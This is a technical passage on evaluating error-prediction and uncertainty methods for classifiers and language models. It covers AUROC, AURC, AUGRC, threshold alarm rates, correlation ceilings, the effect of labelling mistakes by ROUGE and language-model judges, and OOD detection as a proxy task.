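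If an error model ranks well but its scores have the wrong scale, a developer can use labelled data to fit a curve that converts the scores into error rates. The converted predictions then need their own direct test on held-out outputs.

### Comparisons across base models

AUROC is a fair way to compare two error models on the same outputs from the same base model, but it can mislead when the base models differ. Suppose a speech recogniser makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 messages, all hard to spot, and the error model has an AUROC of 0.70. A second recogniser makes the same 100 mistakes and another 100 obvious ones, such as blank transcripts. Each obvious mistake has a 99% chance of getting a higher predicted error than a randomly chosen correct output. If nothing else changes, the AUROC rises to 0.845, the average of 0.70 and 0.99, even though the error model is no better at detecting the hard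 mistakes and the second recogniser is worse than the first.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, which introduced the FD-Shifts benchmark for image classifiers. Many methods of estimating confidence also change the classifier, for example by giving it a different loss function. The classifier then makes different mistakes under each method, so each method is effectively tested on different data. A loss head trained jointly with the base model can have the same effect.

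Jaeger and colleagues argue that people want to avoid silent failures, wrong outputs that nobody flags, and that developers can do this by preventing mistakes or detecting them. They therefore want to score the classifier and its error model as one system. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC would reveal the blank transcripts, but someone would then have to decide how to weigh one against the other. AURC combines the two in a single number, and they recommend it as the main score.

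However, AURC depends on the base model's accuracy as well as on how well the error model ranks outputs. If a recogniser is wrong on 5% of messages and its error model assigns scores at random, the AURC is about 0.05. This is better than both the 0.096 in the table and the 0.065 for a perfect ordering of the same ten outputs. A low AURC is therefore not evidence that an error model works. Jaeger and colleagues address this by keeping the classifier's architecture and training the same, with some exceptions, across the methods they compare. Excess AURC reduces the dependence on the base model's accuracy by subtracting the best AURC possible at that accuracy.

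*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) makes a different criticism, that AURC gives too much weight to mistakes with very high confidence. For example, suppose a base model makes three mistakes in ten outputs. In order of predicted error, error model A places the mistakes third, ninth and tenth, and error model B places them sixth, seventh and eighth.

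| Outputs accepted | Mistakes accepted with A | Mistakes accepted with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |

A has the higher AUROC, 0.76 against 0.71, but the worse AURC, 0.174 against 0.146. This is because AURC uses the error rate among accepted outputs, so a mistake counts more when few outputs have been accepted. One mistake among three accepted outputs is an error rate of 33%, while one among eight is 12.5%. With ten outputs, moving a mistake from first place to second lowers the AURC by 0.1, but moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011.

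*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* proposes dividing the number of accepted mistakes by all outputs instead. The area under the resulting curve is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. Each move of one place now counts the same. For outputs that are either right or wrong, and a base model with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

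Lower AUGRC values are better. A scores 0.095 and B scores 0.105, so A is better by AUGRC, as it is by AUROC. AUGRC also gives a sensible result for the blank transcripts. The first recogniser, with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.70, has an AUGRC of 0.032. The second, with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.845, has a worse AUGRC of 0.045.

Whether A or B is the better error model depends on how many outputs the phone accepts, so AUGRC alone can't determine it. A lets fewer mistakes through if the phone accepts seven to nine of the ten outputs, but if it accepts three to five, A lets one through and B lets none through. A hospital that acts automatically only on its most certain cases has good reason to care about the kind of confident mistake that AURC penalizes heavily. Both scores average over every possible coverage, including many that a particular user would never choose.

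The formula also shows that when the base model is fixed, and its accuracy *a* is therefore constant, AUGRC falls linearly as AUROC rises. The two scores then always rank error models in the same order, so AUGRC adds nothing. AUGRC also still rewards accuracy. The recogniser with 5% mistakes and a random error model scores 0.025, which is better than the 0.065 for the ten outputs in the original table. To judge an error model, it is better to hold the base model fixed and report AUROC. AUGRC is more useful for choosing between complete systems, provided that accuracy is reported next to it.

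### Alarms at a fixed threshold

A working monitor has one threshold, and users notice how many alarms it raises and how many of them are real. Suppose a base model is wrong on 1% of outputs, and its monitor flags 90% of the mistakes (its recall) and 5% of the correct outputs (its false-alarm rate). Among 10,000 outputs, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 mistakes and 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs. A reviewer gets 585 alarms, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are real.

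The monitor is still useful. Only ten of the 9,415 outputs it accepts are mistakes, so the error rate falls from 1% among all outputs to about 0.1% among accepted ones. But the reviewer will see more than five false alarms for every real one and may stop reading the alarms carefully. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

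AUROC doesn't reveal this, because it doesn't depend on how common mistakes are. For a monitor that returns only "alarm" or "no alarm", AUROC is the average of the recall and the share of correct outputs it doesn't flag. Here those are 90% and 95%, so the AUROC is 0.925, which most papers would present as a strong result. If the base model were wrong on 20% of outputs and the two rates stayed the same, the AUROC would still be 0.925, but 1,800 of 2,200 alarms would be real. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that some uses need a score for a single threshold or a range of coverage, instead of an average over all of them. A report for such uses should give the recall, the false-alarm rate and the number of alarms expected at the base model's actual error rate. These figures may still change on new kinds of data.

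Some benchmarks ask a language model for a plain yes or no, so the threshold is hidden inside the model. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 453 difficult questions, 198 from GPQA-Diamond (a set of expert-level questions) and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam. The model answers a question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows how to solve the same question. Its self-assessment accuracy is the share of cases in which it said "yes" and answered correctly or said "no" and answered wrongly.

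A model that always answers "yes" gets a score equal to its own accuracy on the questions, and a model that always answers "no" gets 100 minus its accuracy. At least one of these scores must be 50 or more, so a model can reach 50 without being able to predict which questions it will get right. Li and colleagues list a random baseline of 20.2, but a model that chose "yes" or "no" with equal probability would average 50 at any accuracy. A score of 45 is therefore worse than random guessing, even though it would look like clear evidence of self-knowledge when compared with the published baseline.

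Mixing sources creates another shortcut. Suppose a model answers 80% of the GPQA-Diamond questions and 10% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly. If it predicts "yes" for every question from the first source and "no" for every question from the second, it scores about 86. These predictions reflect real information about which source is harder, but they don't identify which questions within either source the model will get wrong.

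Comparing people with models is even harder, because a person who gets every question wrong and says "no" every time scores 100. Li and colleagues report that the weakest of three human groups scored 50.6% higher than the median model on self-awareness, the category that includes this test. The researchers left two of the category's four tests out of the human study as unsuitable for people, and fixed the human score on a third at 100% after a pilot. Human scores could therefore vary only on self-assessment accuracy, and some of the human lead could come from people getting more questions wrong.

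A tester could avoid most of these problems by averaging the share of right answers that came with a "yes" and the share of wrong answers that came with a "no". A model that always gives the same reply then scores 50%, whatever its accuracy. If the tester calculates this average separately for each source, the model that only tells the two sources apart also scores 50%.

### The ceiling on correlation

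When errors are amounts, such as the distance by which a robot misjudges a cup's position, researchers often report the correlation between the predicted uncertainty and the absolute error. Even a perfect error model usually can't reach a correlation of 1.

Suppose a robot's errors follow a bell curve around zero. Their standard deviation is 1 cm in good light and 2 cm in poor light, and each kind of light occurs half the time. The error model always predicts the correct standard deviation. Still, about 38% of the errors in poor light are smaller than 1 cm, and about 32% of those in good light are larger than 1 cm. The correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error is only about 0.39, and no other prediction based on the light could correlate better.

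The ceiling depends on how much the difficulty varies. If the standard deviation in poor light were 10 cm, the same perfect error model would have a correlation of about 0.64. If it were 1,000 cm, the correlation would still be below 0.69. An error model with a correlation of 0.60 on very mixed data may therefore be worse than one with 0.35 on uniform data. Adding some very easy and some very hard cases to a test set will usually raise the correlation, even if the error model stays the same.

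Averaging errors within bins also raises the correlation. If a researcher sorts the robot's errors into two bins by predicted standard deviation and averages each bin, the averages will be close to 0.8 cm and 1.6 cm, in proportion to the predictions. The correlation for bin averages can be close to 1 even when the correlation for individual errors is 0.39, so the two are not comparable.

Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the sorted list. It ignores scale, so it can compare a standard deviation in centimetres with a probe score that has no unit. It needs no threshold or bins, and a single very large error can't dominate it. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, recommends it over ordinary correlation because the relationship between uncertainty and error may not be a straight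 line. These advantages are useful for deciding which predictions to check first. But the maximum Spearman correlation is below 1, for the same reason as with ordinary correlation.

### Pernot's reference curves

The confidence curve is the equivalent of the risk–coverage curve for numerical errors. A tester removes the predictions with the largest uncertainties, one percent at a time, and plots the average error of those that remain. If the curve falls steadily, large errors tend to go with large uncertainties. In *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, Pernot (2022) accepts a steadily falling curve as sufficient evidence that an error model can pick out predictions with potentially large errors. The curve doesn't show whether the uncertainties are the right size, because doubling all of them leaves it unchanged.

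Researchers usually judge a sparsification curve by comparing it with the curve of an oracle, an imaginary error model that predicts every error exactly and removes the largest first. AUSE, the area under the sparsification error curve, is the area between the two curves after dividing both by the average error of the full test set.

Pernot objects to the oracle in another work of the same year, *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, mainly because an uncertainty describes the spread of possible errors, whereas the oracle would require every error to be exactly as large as its uncertainty. This unfairly makes the robot's error model look far from ideal, even though it has made no mistake. The root-mean-square error over all the robot's errors is 1.58 cm. Removing the half with the larger predicted standard deviation lowers it to 1 cm, while an oracle that removes the larger half of the actual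 errors lowers it to about 0.51 cm. The oracle also depends only on the errors, so comparing a curve with it can't show whether the uncertainties are too large or too small.

Pernot's alternative is to simulate how the confidence curve would look if the predicted uncertainties were correct. For each prediction, the tester draws an artificial error at random from a distribution whose standard deviation is the predicted uncertainty. The tester then computes a confidence curve from these errors and repeats the procedure many times to get an average curve and a band that contains 95% of the simulated curves. If the real curve lies below the band, the uncertainties are too large.

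A ranking curve can detect an error in scale when it is compared with a simulated reference. In one dataset of 2,040 predictions about materials, the uncertainties were too large by a factor of about 1.4. Pernot added up the gaps between the real curve and the reference at 100 points and got 9.5, whereas correct uncertainties would have given a total below 1.1 in 95% of simulations. After he divided every uncertainty by 1.4, the total fell to 0.77, within the new limit of 0.83. The distance from the oracle would not have changed, because dividing every uncertainty by the same number keeps the predictions in the same order.

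The method's weakness is that the tester has to assume a distribution for the artificial errors, because the predicted standard deviation doesn't determine one. For the robot with standard deviations of 1 and 2 cm, the best possible correlation is 0.39 if the errors follow a bell curve and 0.30 if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has more very small and very large errors for the same standard deviation. A measured correlation of 0.30 would therefore be the best possible if the tester assumed a Laplace distribution, but mediocre if the tester assumed a bell curve.

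Pernot examined this problem in his 2024 paper, using nine published datasets of predictions about molecules and materials. He had earlier found that none of them had errors consistent with a bell curve. He advises testers to simulate errors with at least two distribution shapes, such as a bell curve and one with more frequent large errors. If the resulting reference values differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, the score is too sensitive to use for validation. By that standard, he rejects the correlation between uncertainty and absolute error when the shape is unknown. He also says that without a target value, the correlation alone should not be used even to compare methods.

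That last step seems too strict in one narrow case, where two error models predict the errors of the same base model on the same data. The ceiling is then the same for both, so the one with the clearly higher rank correlation orders the errors better. His warning still applies to comparisons between datasets or base models, which are common.

Confidence curves are more robust than correlations in this respect. Pernot found that if the curve plots the root-mean-square error, the average reference is the same for every shape he tried, although the width of the band still varies. If it plots the mean absolute error, the reference also changes with the shape.

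### A disputed result about Spearman correlation

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against Spearman correlation altogether and recommend AUSE instead. They report that the correlation was strongly positive or negative on small test sets and converged to zero as the test sets grew towards 65,536 items. If this were generally true, the score would be useless, because every error model would look worthless on a large enough test set.

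The paper's test design contradicts the claim. The test sets came from an artificial dataset in which x was spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 × |cos(1.5πx)|. The standard deviation therefore ranged from 0 to 0.4, and errors were larger on average where it was higher. An error model that predicts these standard deviations exactly should have a Spearman correlation of about 0.5 with the absolute errors in any large sample. The paper gives 0.028 for the true distribution on 1,000 inputs. Sampling error at that size is only about 0.03, so chance can't explain the difference.

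Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues point out that inputs near x = 0 have similar predicted uncertainties but very different errors. This weakens the correlation and is one reason why it is 0.5 and not 1. They suggest that the effect matters less when the inputs are sparse, but a larger random sample contains the same proportion of such inputs as a smaller one. A larger sample therefore makes the estimate of the correlation more precise without pulling it towards zero.

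The problem is plainer in another of their datasets, where the true values lay at random on one of two curves and the ensemble predicted the midpoint between them. The ensemble's AUSE was 0.007, so sorting by predicted uncertainty was almost the same as sorting by actual error. The Spearman correlation should have been close to 1, but the paper reports −0.042. Correlations between unrelated lists behave as the paper describes, with a typical size of about 0.38 for 8 items and 0.004 for 65,536. A mistake in the calculation, such as pairing uncertainties with the wrong errors, would produce this pattern.

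The same dataset also shows a weakness in AUSE. The ensemble had not learned that there were two curves, and its logarithmic score was 0.81, far worse than the −0.65 of a second model that had learned both. Yet the ensemble had the better AUSE, 0.007 against 0.58. Its predictions fell midway between the curves, so they always missed by half the distance between them, and the error was easy to predict. The second model's predictions fell on one of the curves, so each was either nearly right or wrong by the whole distance, and nothing in the input shows which. As with the blank transcripts, an error model looked better because its base model's errors were more predictable.

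## How outputs are labelled right or wrong

The tests so far assume that the labels they compare predicted errors with are correct. This is reasonable for dictation, where the speaker corrects the text, but less so for a language model's free-text answers, because a right answer can take many forms. Researchers usually label such answers with a correctness function, a procedure that compares each answer with a reference answer and returns "right" or "wrong". Mistakes in the labels can make an error score look much better or worse than it is.

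### Correctness functions and thresholds

The simplest correctness function is exact match, which accepts an answer only if its words match those of a reference answer exactly. Word-overlap functions give partial credit. A common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is the length divided by the number of words in the answer. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Researchers then choose a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, and label answers that score below it wrong.

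Labelling answers by their word overlap with a reference can mark correct answers wrong and wrong answers right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example of each. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a language model gave a correct 12-word sentence that ended in "1813". The reference was just "1813", so the recall is 1, the precision is 1/12 and the F1 score is 0.15. At a threshold of 0.3, the answer counts as wrong. Another answer, "23 episodes", shares one of its two words with the reference, "24 episodes", so it scores 0.5 and counts as right. In general, an answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), so at this threshold a correct answer of six or more words counts as wrong whenever the reference is a single word.

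Embedding-based functions compare the meanings of texts instead of their words. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the function measures how similar the lists are. An answer is labelled right if its similarity to the reference is above a chosen threshold. A language-model judge is a second language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and labels whether the answer matches the reference. People can also do this, but they are slow and expensive.

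When answers are labelled by score, the threshold for counting an answer as right has a large effect on the labels. Santilli and colleagues compared several labelling functions with human raters. Agreement changed sharply with the threshold for both the ROUGE-L F1 score and an embedding-based score. The best threshold differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen threshold gave almost every answer the same label.

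Few researchers check their automatic labels against human judgement. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Language-model judges were the most common way to label outputs, used in 26 papers, followed by word overlap in 19. Only six papers used human labels, and 14 of the other 61 compared their automatic labels with human judgement.

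A researcher who tries several correctness functions can also pick the one that makes a favoured method look best. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. One simple method uses the probability of the least likely word-piece in the answer. It ranked among the top three of 14 methods in 12.5% of comparisons when they averaged over several language-model judges, and in 50% when they chose the function that suited it best. Choosing the correctness function before looking at any results prevents this.

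### Independent and shared mistakes

Santilli and colleagues show that the damage depends on whether the label mistakes are related to the error score. Suppose first that they are not, so that among right answers, those with a high predicted error are no more likely to get a false label than those with a low one, and the same holds among wrong answers. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

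measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

The mistakes pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor. In a large sample, the methods still rank in the same order as long as a + b is greater than 1. But the gaps between them shrink, so a tester needs more data to see which method is better.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark with 10% of its labels wrong, on which a method that predicts errors perfectly would score 0.90. That figure is correct when half of the answers are right, because 90% of the labels in each class are then correct. The score falls much further when errors are rare. Suppose a base model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a random 10% of the labels are flipped. The answers labelled wrong now include 90 real mistakes and 90 right answers, so only half of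 those labels are correct. The perfect method then scores 0.74, and a reader could easily think it mediocre.

Labelling mistakes that are related to the error score do more than shrink the gaps. The table below has eight answers to questions with one-word references. An answer is right if it contains the reference, but its label comes from a ROUGE-L F1 score with a threshold of 0.3. We compare two error scores, which are the number of words in the answer and the prediction of an error model that doesn't use length.

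| Words in answer | In fact | Label | Error model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | right | 0.3 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | 0.8 |
| 4 | right | right | 0.2 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | 0.6 |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | 0.4 |
| 8 | right | **wrong** | 0.1 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | 0.9 |
| 12 | right | **wrong** | 0.5 |

Length predicts errors no better than chance when judged by the facts. It orders 8 of the 16 pairs of right and wrong answers correctly (AUROC 0.50), while the error model orders 15 correctly (0.94). When judged by the labels, length orders 11 of 12 pairs correctly (0.92), and the error model's AUROC falls to 0.83. Length scores higher on the labels because the labels and the length score both penalise long answers. If the two false labels had instead fallen on a random two of the four right answers, length would have averaged 0.50 and the error model 0.79, which ranks them correctly.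 A larger sample would not correct the reversal, because the same kind of mistake would recur in it.

Real uncertainty scores can have the same fault. A language model writes its answer one word-piece at a time and gives each piece a probability. A popular score multiplies these probabilities and treats a low result as a sign of risk. Each probability is at most 1, so longer answers tend to be rated riskier whether or not they are true. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could cause a similar problem, because they lower an answer's probability and also make it less likely to share words with the reference.

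### How the labels change the rankings

Santilli and colleagues put questions from four datasets to four language models and told them to reply in a single brief but complete sentence. They computed eight uncertainty scores for the answers and labelled the answers with seven correctness functions. Changing only the labels changed how the methods ranked. Answer length, a baseline, did about as well as the other methods under the word-overlap and embedding-based labels, but came last under the labels from language-model judges. The rankings of the multiplied probability, perplexity (which is high when a model gave its own words low probabilities on average) and trained probes also changed substantially.

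Four people each rated 450 answers from one of the models, which helped show which labels to trust. Labels from the two language-model judges matched the human ratings most closely, followed by those from a version of ROUGE-L that accepts any answer containing all the words of the reference in order. The ranking of the methods was more stable under these three functions. The ROUGE-L version doesn't depend on answer length, but a model could exploit it by listing several guesses.

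The Illusion of Progress compared labels from ROUGE-L, at a threshold of 0.3, with labels from GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge. Three people then checked 200 answers that Mistral-7B had given to questions from NQ-Open, a dataset of Google searches. Agreement with the human labels was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge. These figures appear to be Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

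The following counts are calculated from the published precision and recall. People called 70 of the 200 answers wrong, and ROUGE and the judge each caught 67 of those. But ROUGE also marked 100 of the 130 right answers as wrong, compared with 24 for the judge, so its precision in finding wrong answers was only 0.401. (One passage of the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to miss errors, which its own table contradicts.) The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both agreement figures would probably be higher on a random sample. Even so, the two must have disagreed on at least 31% of the answers in the full dataset when Mistral saw no example answers in its prompt, because its measured accuracy was 7.8% by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge.

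On that dataset, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. This is a drop of 31% from the starting value; *The Illusion of Progress* reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower value. Since guessing already scores 0.5, it is more natural to compare perplexity's lead over guessing, which fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

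This was the worst case. For Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the study, perplexity's average AUROC over three datasets was 0.715 with ROUGE labels and 0.725 with the judge's. Mistral often ignored the instruction to be brief, which made ROUGE's bias against long answers matter more. When the prompt included five short example answers, the fall for Mistral on NQ-Open was smaller, from 0.804 to 0.632. The AUROC of the researchers' own method, which measures how varied a model's internal numbers are, also fell for Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.925 with ROUGE labels to 0.678 with the judge's. They present this as an example of how bad labels can mislead people who develop new methods.

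### Probabilities under bad labels

Labelling mistakes also distort scores that test probabilities, because a confident answer that is right but labelled wrong looks like overconfidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes answers that exact match had rejected for trivial reasons, such as "Hazell" in place of "James Hazell". It also describes a reference answer that gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. Correcting these mistakes raised measured accuracy by three to four points and made the models look substantially better calibrated.

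Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, worked out what such mistakes do to a comparison of Brier scores. With g₁ and g₂ again as the predictions of two error models, let d be the mistake in an output's label: 1 if a right answer is labelled wrong, −1 if a wrong answer is labelled right, and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two squared gaps then shifts by

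−2d(g₁ − g₂)

Labelling mistakes, like chance variation in the outcomes, affect the comparison between two error models only on outputs where their predictions differ. On those outputs, labelling a right answer wrong always favours the model that predicted the higher error probability. Suppose one model predicts an error probability of 0 for a right answer and the other predicts 0.28. If the answer is labelled right, the squared gaps between prediction and label are 0 and 0.08, so the first model scores better. If it is labelled wrong, the squared gaps are 1 and 0.52, so the second scores better.

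In their pilot study, Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose between a language model's stated confidence and several alternatives, most of them adjusted versions fitted to the same kind of labels. On 141 new answers, the chosen alternatives had a Brier score 0.239 better than the stated confidence when exact match labelled the answers, but 0.103 worse when people did. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 answers that people judged right and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong, so all its mistakes favoured lower confidence. A monitor that accepted answers with at least 80% confidence would have accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 with the chosen alternatives than with the stated confidence, and only 8 fewer wrong ones.

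The effect was much weaker in a repeat of the study. On 144 answers to new questions, the choice made with exact match was only 0.017 worse when judged by human labels, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The reversal in the pilot is therefore good evidence that label mistakes can lead to a bad choice, but not that they usually do.

The repeat study also shows that it matters how refusals are labelled. The 144 answers left out 32 cases in which the model declined to answer. If these count as failures, the difference grows to 0.051 and the interval no longer includes zero. Neither treatment is obviously correct, because "I don't know" doesn't answer the question but doesn't state a falsehood either. The Illusion of Progress counts refusals as wrong, and in one of its tests Llama refused 692 of 3,610 questions. A method that only recognised refusals would get credit for detecting errors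 in that test.

### Wrong and incomplete references

Even a good method of comparing answers with references can mislabel answers when the references are wrong or incomplete. Feng and colleagues audited the reference lists for 52 questions and found that 11 of the lists were partly wrong. They also studied a public collection of answers from five systems, already labelled using references, and estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong were in fact right, while only about 4% of those labelled right were wrong.

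Language-model judges that are given only the references inherit these gaps. Feng and colleagues gave several judges 26 answers that had been marked wrong against the references but that people had found to be right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average scores were between 0.29 and 0.34. Judges that also received facts from an outside source had average scores between 0.65 and 0.78.

Gaps in the reference answers can also affect human raters' labels, depending on the raters' instructions. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to decide only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and to ignore their own knowledge. High agreement between these raters and a judge shows that the judge compares texts well, but the labels could still be wrong. In Feng and colleagues' main test, annotators saw no references and looked up the facts themselves.

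If a question lacks a condition and its official answer is wrong, a model with low confidence gets credit for predicting an error that was in the benchmark rather than in the model's answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes repairs to flawed questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark behind many of the calibration figures quoted earlier. Language models stated higher confidence on the repaired questions than on the originals, so low confidence may help to find bad questions.

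Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm to deal with gaps in the reference answers. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, and otherwise consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia. A language model writes the note from the question alone, so the answer being graded can't influence its facts. On 384 fresh answers with human labels, FactForm's average error, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight older graders. It cost about four times as much per answer as an ordinary judge, and its advantage on this measure disappeared when it used a different language model. In a separate test of choosing between confidence rules, it led to the same slightly worse choice as six of the older graders.

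### Checking the judge

Language-model judges are the best automatic option in most of these studies, but their mistakes can also be related to the error score. Suppose a language model confidently repeats a popular misconception, and the judge is a larger model trained by the same company on similar data. The judge may share the misconception and label the answer right, especially if the reference is ambiguous. An error model that predicted little error is then wrongly counted as accurate. Santilli and colleagues warn about the extreme case, in which one language model supplies both the labels and the uncertainty score. In their experiments, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, came from the same family as one of the tested models.

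Error models trained on a judge's labels can also learn the judge's biases. If the judge is biased against long answers, the error model learns to predict more error for them, and the same judge's labels will make those predictions look correct at test time. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a Qwen model labels the training data and a Llama model labels the test data. This removes the biases specific to one judge, but two judges that rely on the same incomplete reference will still make some of the same mistakes.

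Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then taking the mean. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured performance could reach 0.04, and using four judges cut it roughly in half. But averaging has a similar limit because, as Feng and colleagues point out, it can't remove a mistake that all the judges make.

People have to check a judge's labels to find out whether it is good enough, and high overall agreement is not sufficient evidence. Suppose a monitor accepts 500 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds ten mistakes among those 500, an error rate of 2%. If the judge missed another ten confident falsehoods among them and labelled everything else correctly, its labels are 99% accurate, but the true error rate among accepted answers is 4%. Small checks are also imprecise. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), researchers inspected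 100 outputs and disagreed with the judge on one. Even if the judge had labelled all 100, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 5%.

Ilia and Aziz tested judges more directly. They had people label about 100 answers for each of 12 combinations of language model and question set. They then ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC, first using the human labels and then using labels from many automatic labellers. A labeller's agreement with people only roughly predicted how well it ranked the scores. The worst labellers could reverse the ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the score that was weakest by human labels had an average rank of 1.3 under these labellers, where 1 is best, and the strongest had an average rank of 6.3.

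They also report that label mistakes lower the AUROC of the best scores most. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the best score's AUROC fell from 0.92 with human labels to an average of 0.81 with the better labellers, while the worst score's fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Much of this is expected, since by the formula for independent mistakes, labels that reduce 0.92 to 0.81 would reduce 0.69 to 0.64. With only 100 answers, the score that ranks first by human labels has probably also benefited from some luck, which another set of labels would partly remove.

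A tester should have people label a random sample of the outputs, compute the AUROC of each error score with both the human labels and the judge's, and see whether the conclusions agree. She should also check whether the judge makes more mistakes on outputs with low predicted error, since a monitor would accept those. The judge should be checked again whenever the error scores or the kind of question changes.

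Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the output, for example by running code against tests or verifying the solution to an equation. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend including such tasks. For longer texts, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces SALT, a benchmark in which every input has one fixed correct output. Labels from these tasks are exact, but an error model that detects faulty code may detect false statements about history poorly. Open questions still need human labels, at least for a sample.

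## Proxy tasks and downstream gains

Labelled errors can be expensive, late or unreliable, so some researchers test an error model on a proxy task instead, such as telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Others use its predictions, for example to choose training data, and treat any resulting improvement (a downstream gain) as evidence that the predictions are accurate. A good result on either test supports the error predictions only if it depends on their accuracy, and it often depends on something else.

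### Why correlation does not carry over

Suppose an error model's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with how unusual each input is, and unusualness has a correlation of 0.7 with the base model's error. It is tempting to conclude that the scores must also correlate with the error. But if a and b are the two known correlations, the third can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

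With a = b = 0.7, that range runs from −0.02 to 1. The error model might predict errors perfectly or not at all.

Suppose dictated messages are unusual for two unrelated reasons, background noise and rare names, and a tester adds the two together to get a proxy for unusualness. If both vary by the same amount, each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the total, so an error model that responds only to noise does well on the proxy. But if all the recogniser's mistakes come from rare names, the same error model has a correlation of zero with the mistakes.

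Two high correlations limit how low the third can be. If both are 0.9, the third is at least 0.62. Two positive correlations a and b guarantee that the third is positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1, and few proxies have evidence that strong.

A better justification for a proxy is that the error models that score best on it also score best against measured errors. To check this, a researcher scores several error models both ways, across many base models and datasets. With only two error models, the proxy and the direct test would agree half the time by chance, so agreement on three datasets would be weak evidence. The check also requires the labels that the proxy is meant to make unnecessary, so the proxy saves work only on later, similar tasks.

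### OOD detection

The most popular proxy is detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because models are expected to do well on inputs like those they trained on and badly on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They compared using a monitor to reject OOD inputs with using it to reject inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

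Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images differs from detecting a classifier's errors because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. It is also unclear which images should count as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. A researcher who builds an OOD test has to decide at which level the images become OOD, and that decision changes every monitor's score. A test of whether monitors detect the classifier's errors doesn't require this decision.

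Suppose a test set has 1,000 familiar inputs, on which the base model is 95% accurate, and 1,000 shifted inputs, on which it is 80% accurate. The model makes 50 mistakes on the familiar inputs and 200 on the shifted ones. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the shifted inputs and nothing else. It catches 200 of the 250 mistakes, or 80%, but the model is right on 800 of the 1,000 rejected inputs.

Now compare it with an error monitor that flags 80% of the mistakes and 10% of the right outputs, whether or not the input is familiar:

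| Monitor | AUROC for detecting shifted inputs | AUROC for detecting mistakes | Mistakes caught (of 250) | Right outputs rejected (of 1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect OOD detector | 1.00 | 0.67 | 200 | 800 |
| Error monitor | 0.55 | 0.85 | 200 | 175 |

The error monitor catches as many mistakes and rejects far fewer correct outputs, but it looks only slightly better than guessing on the proxy task.

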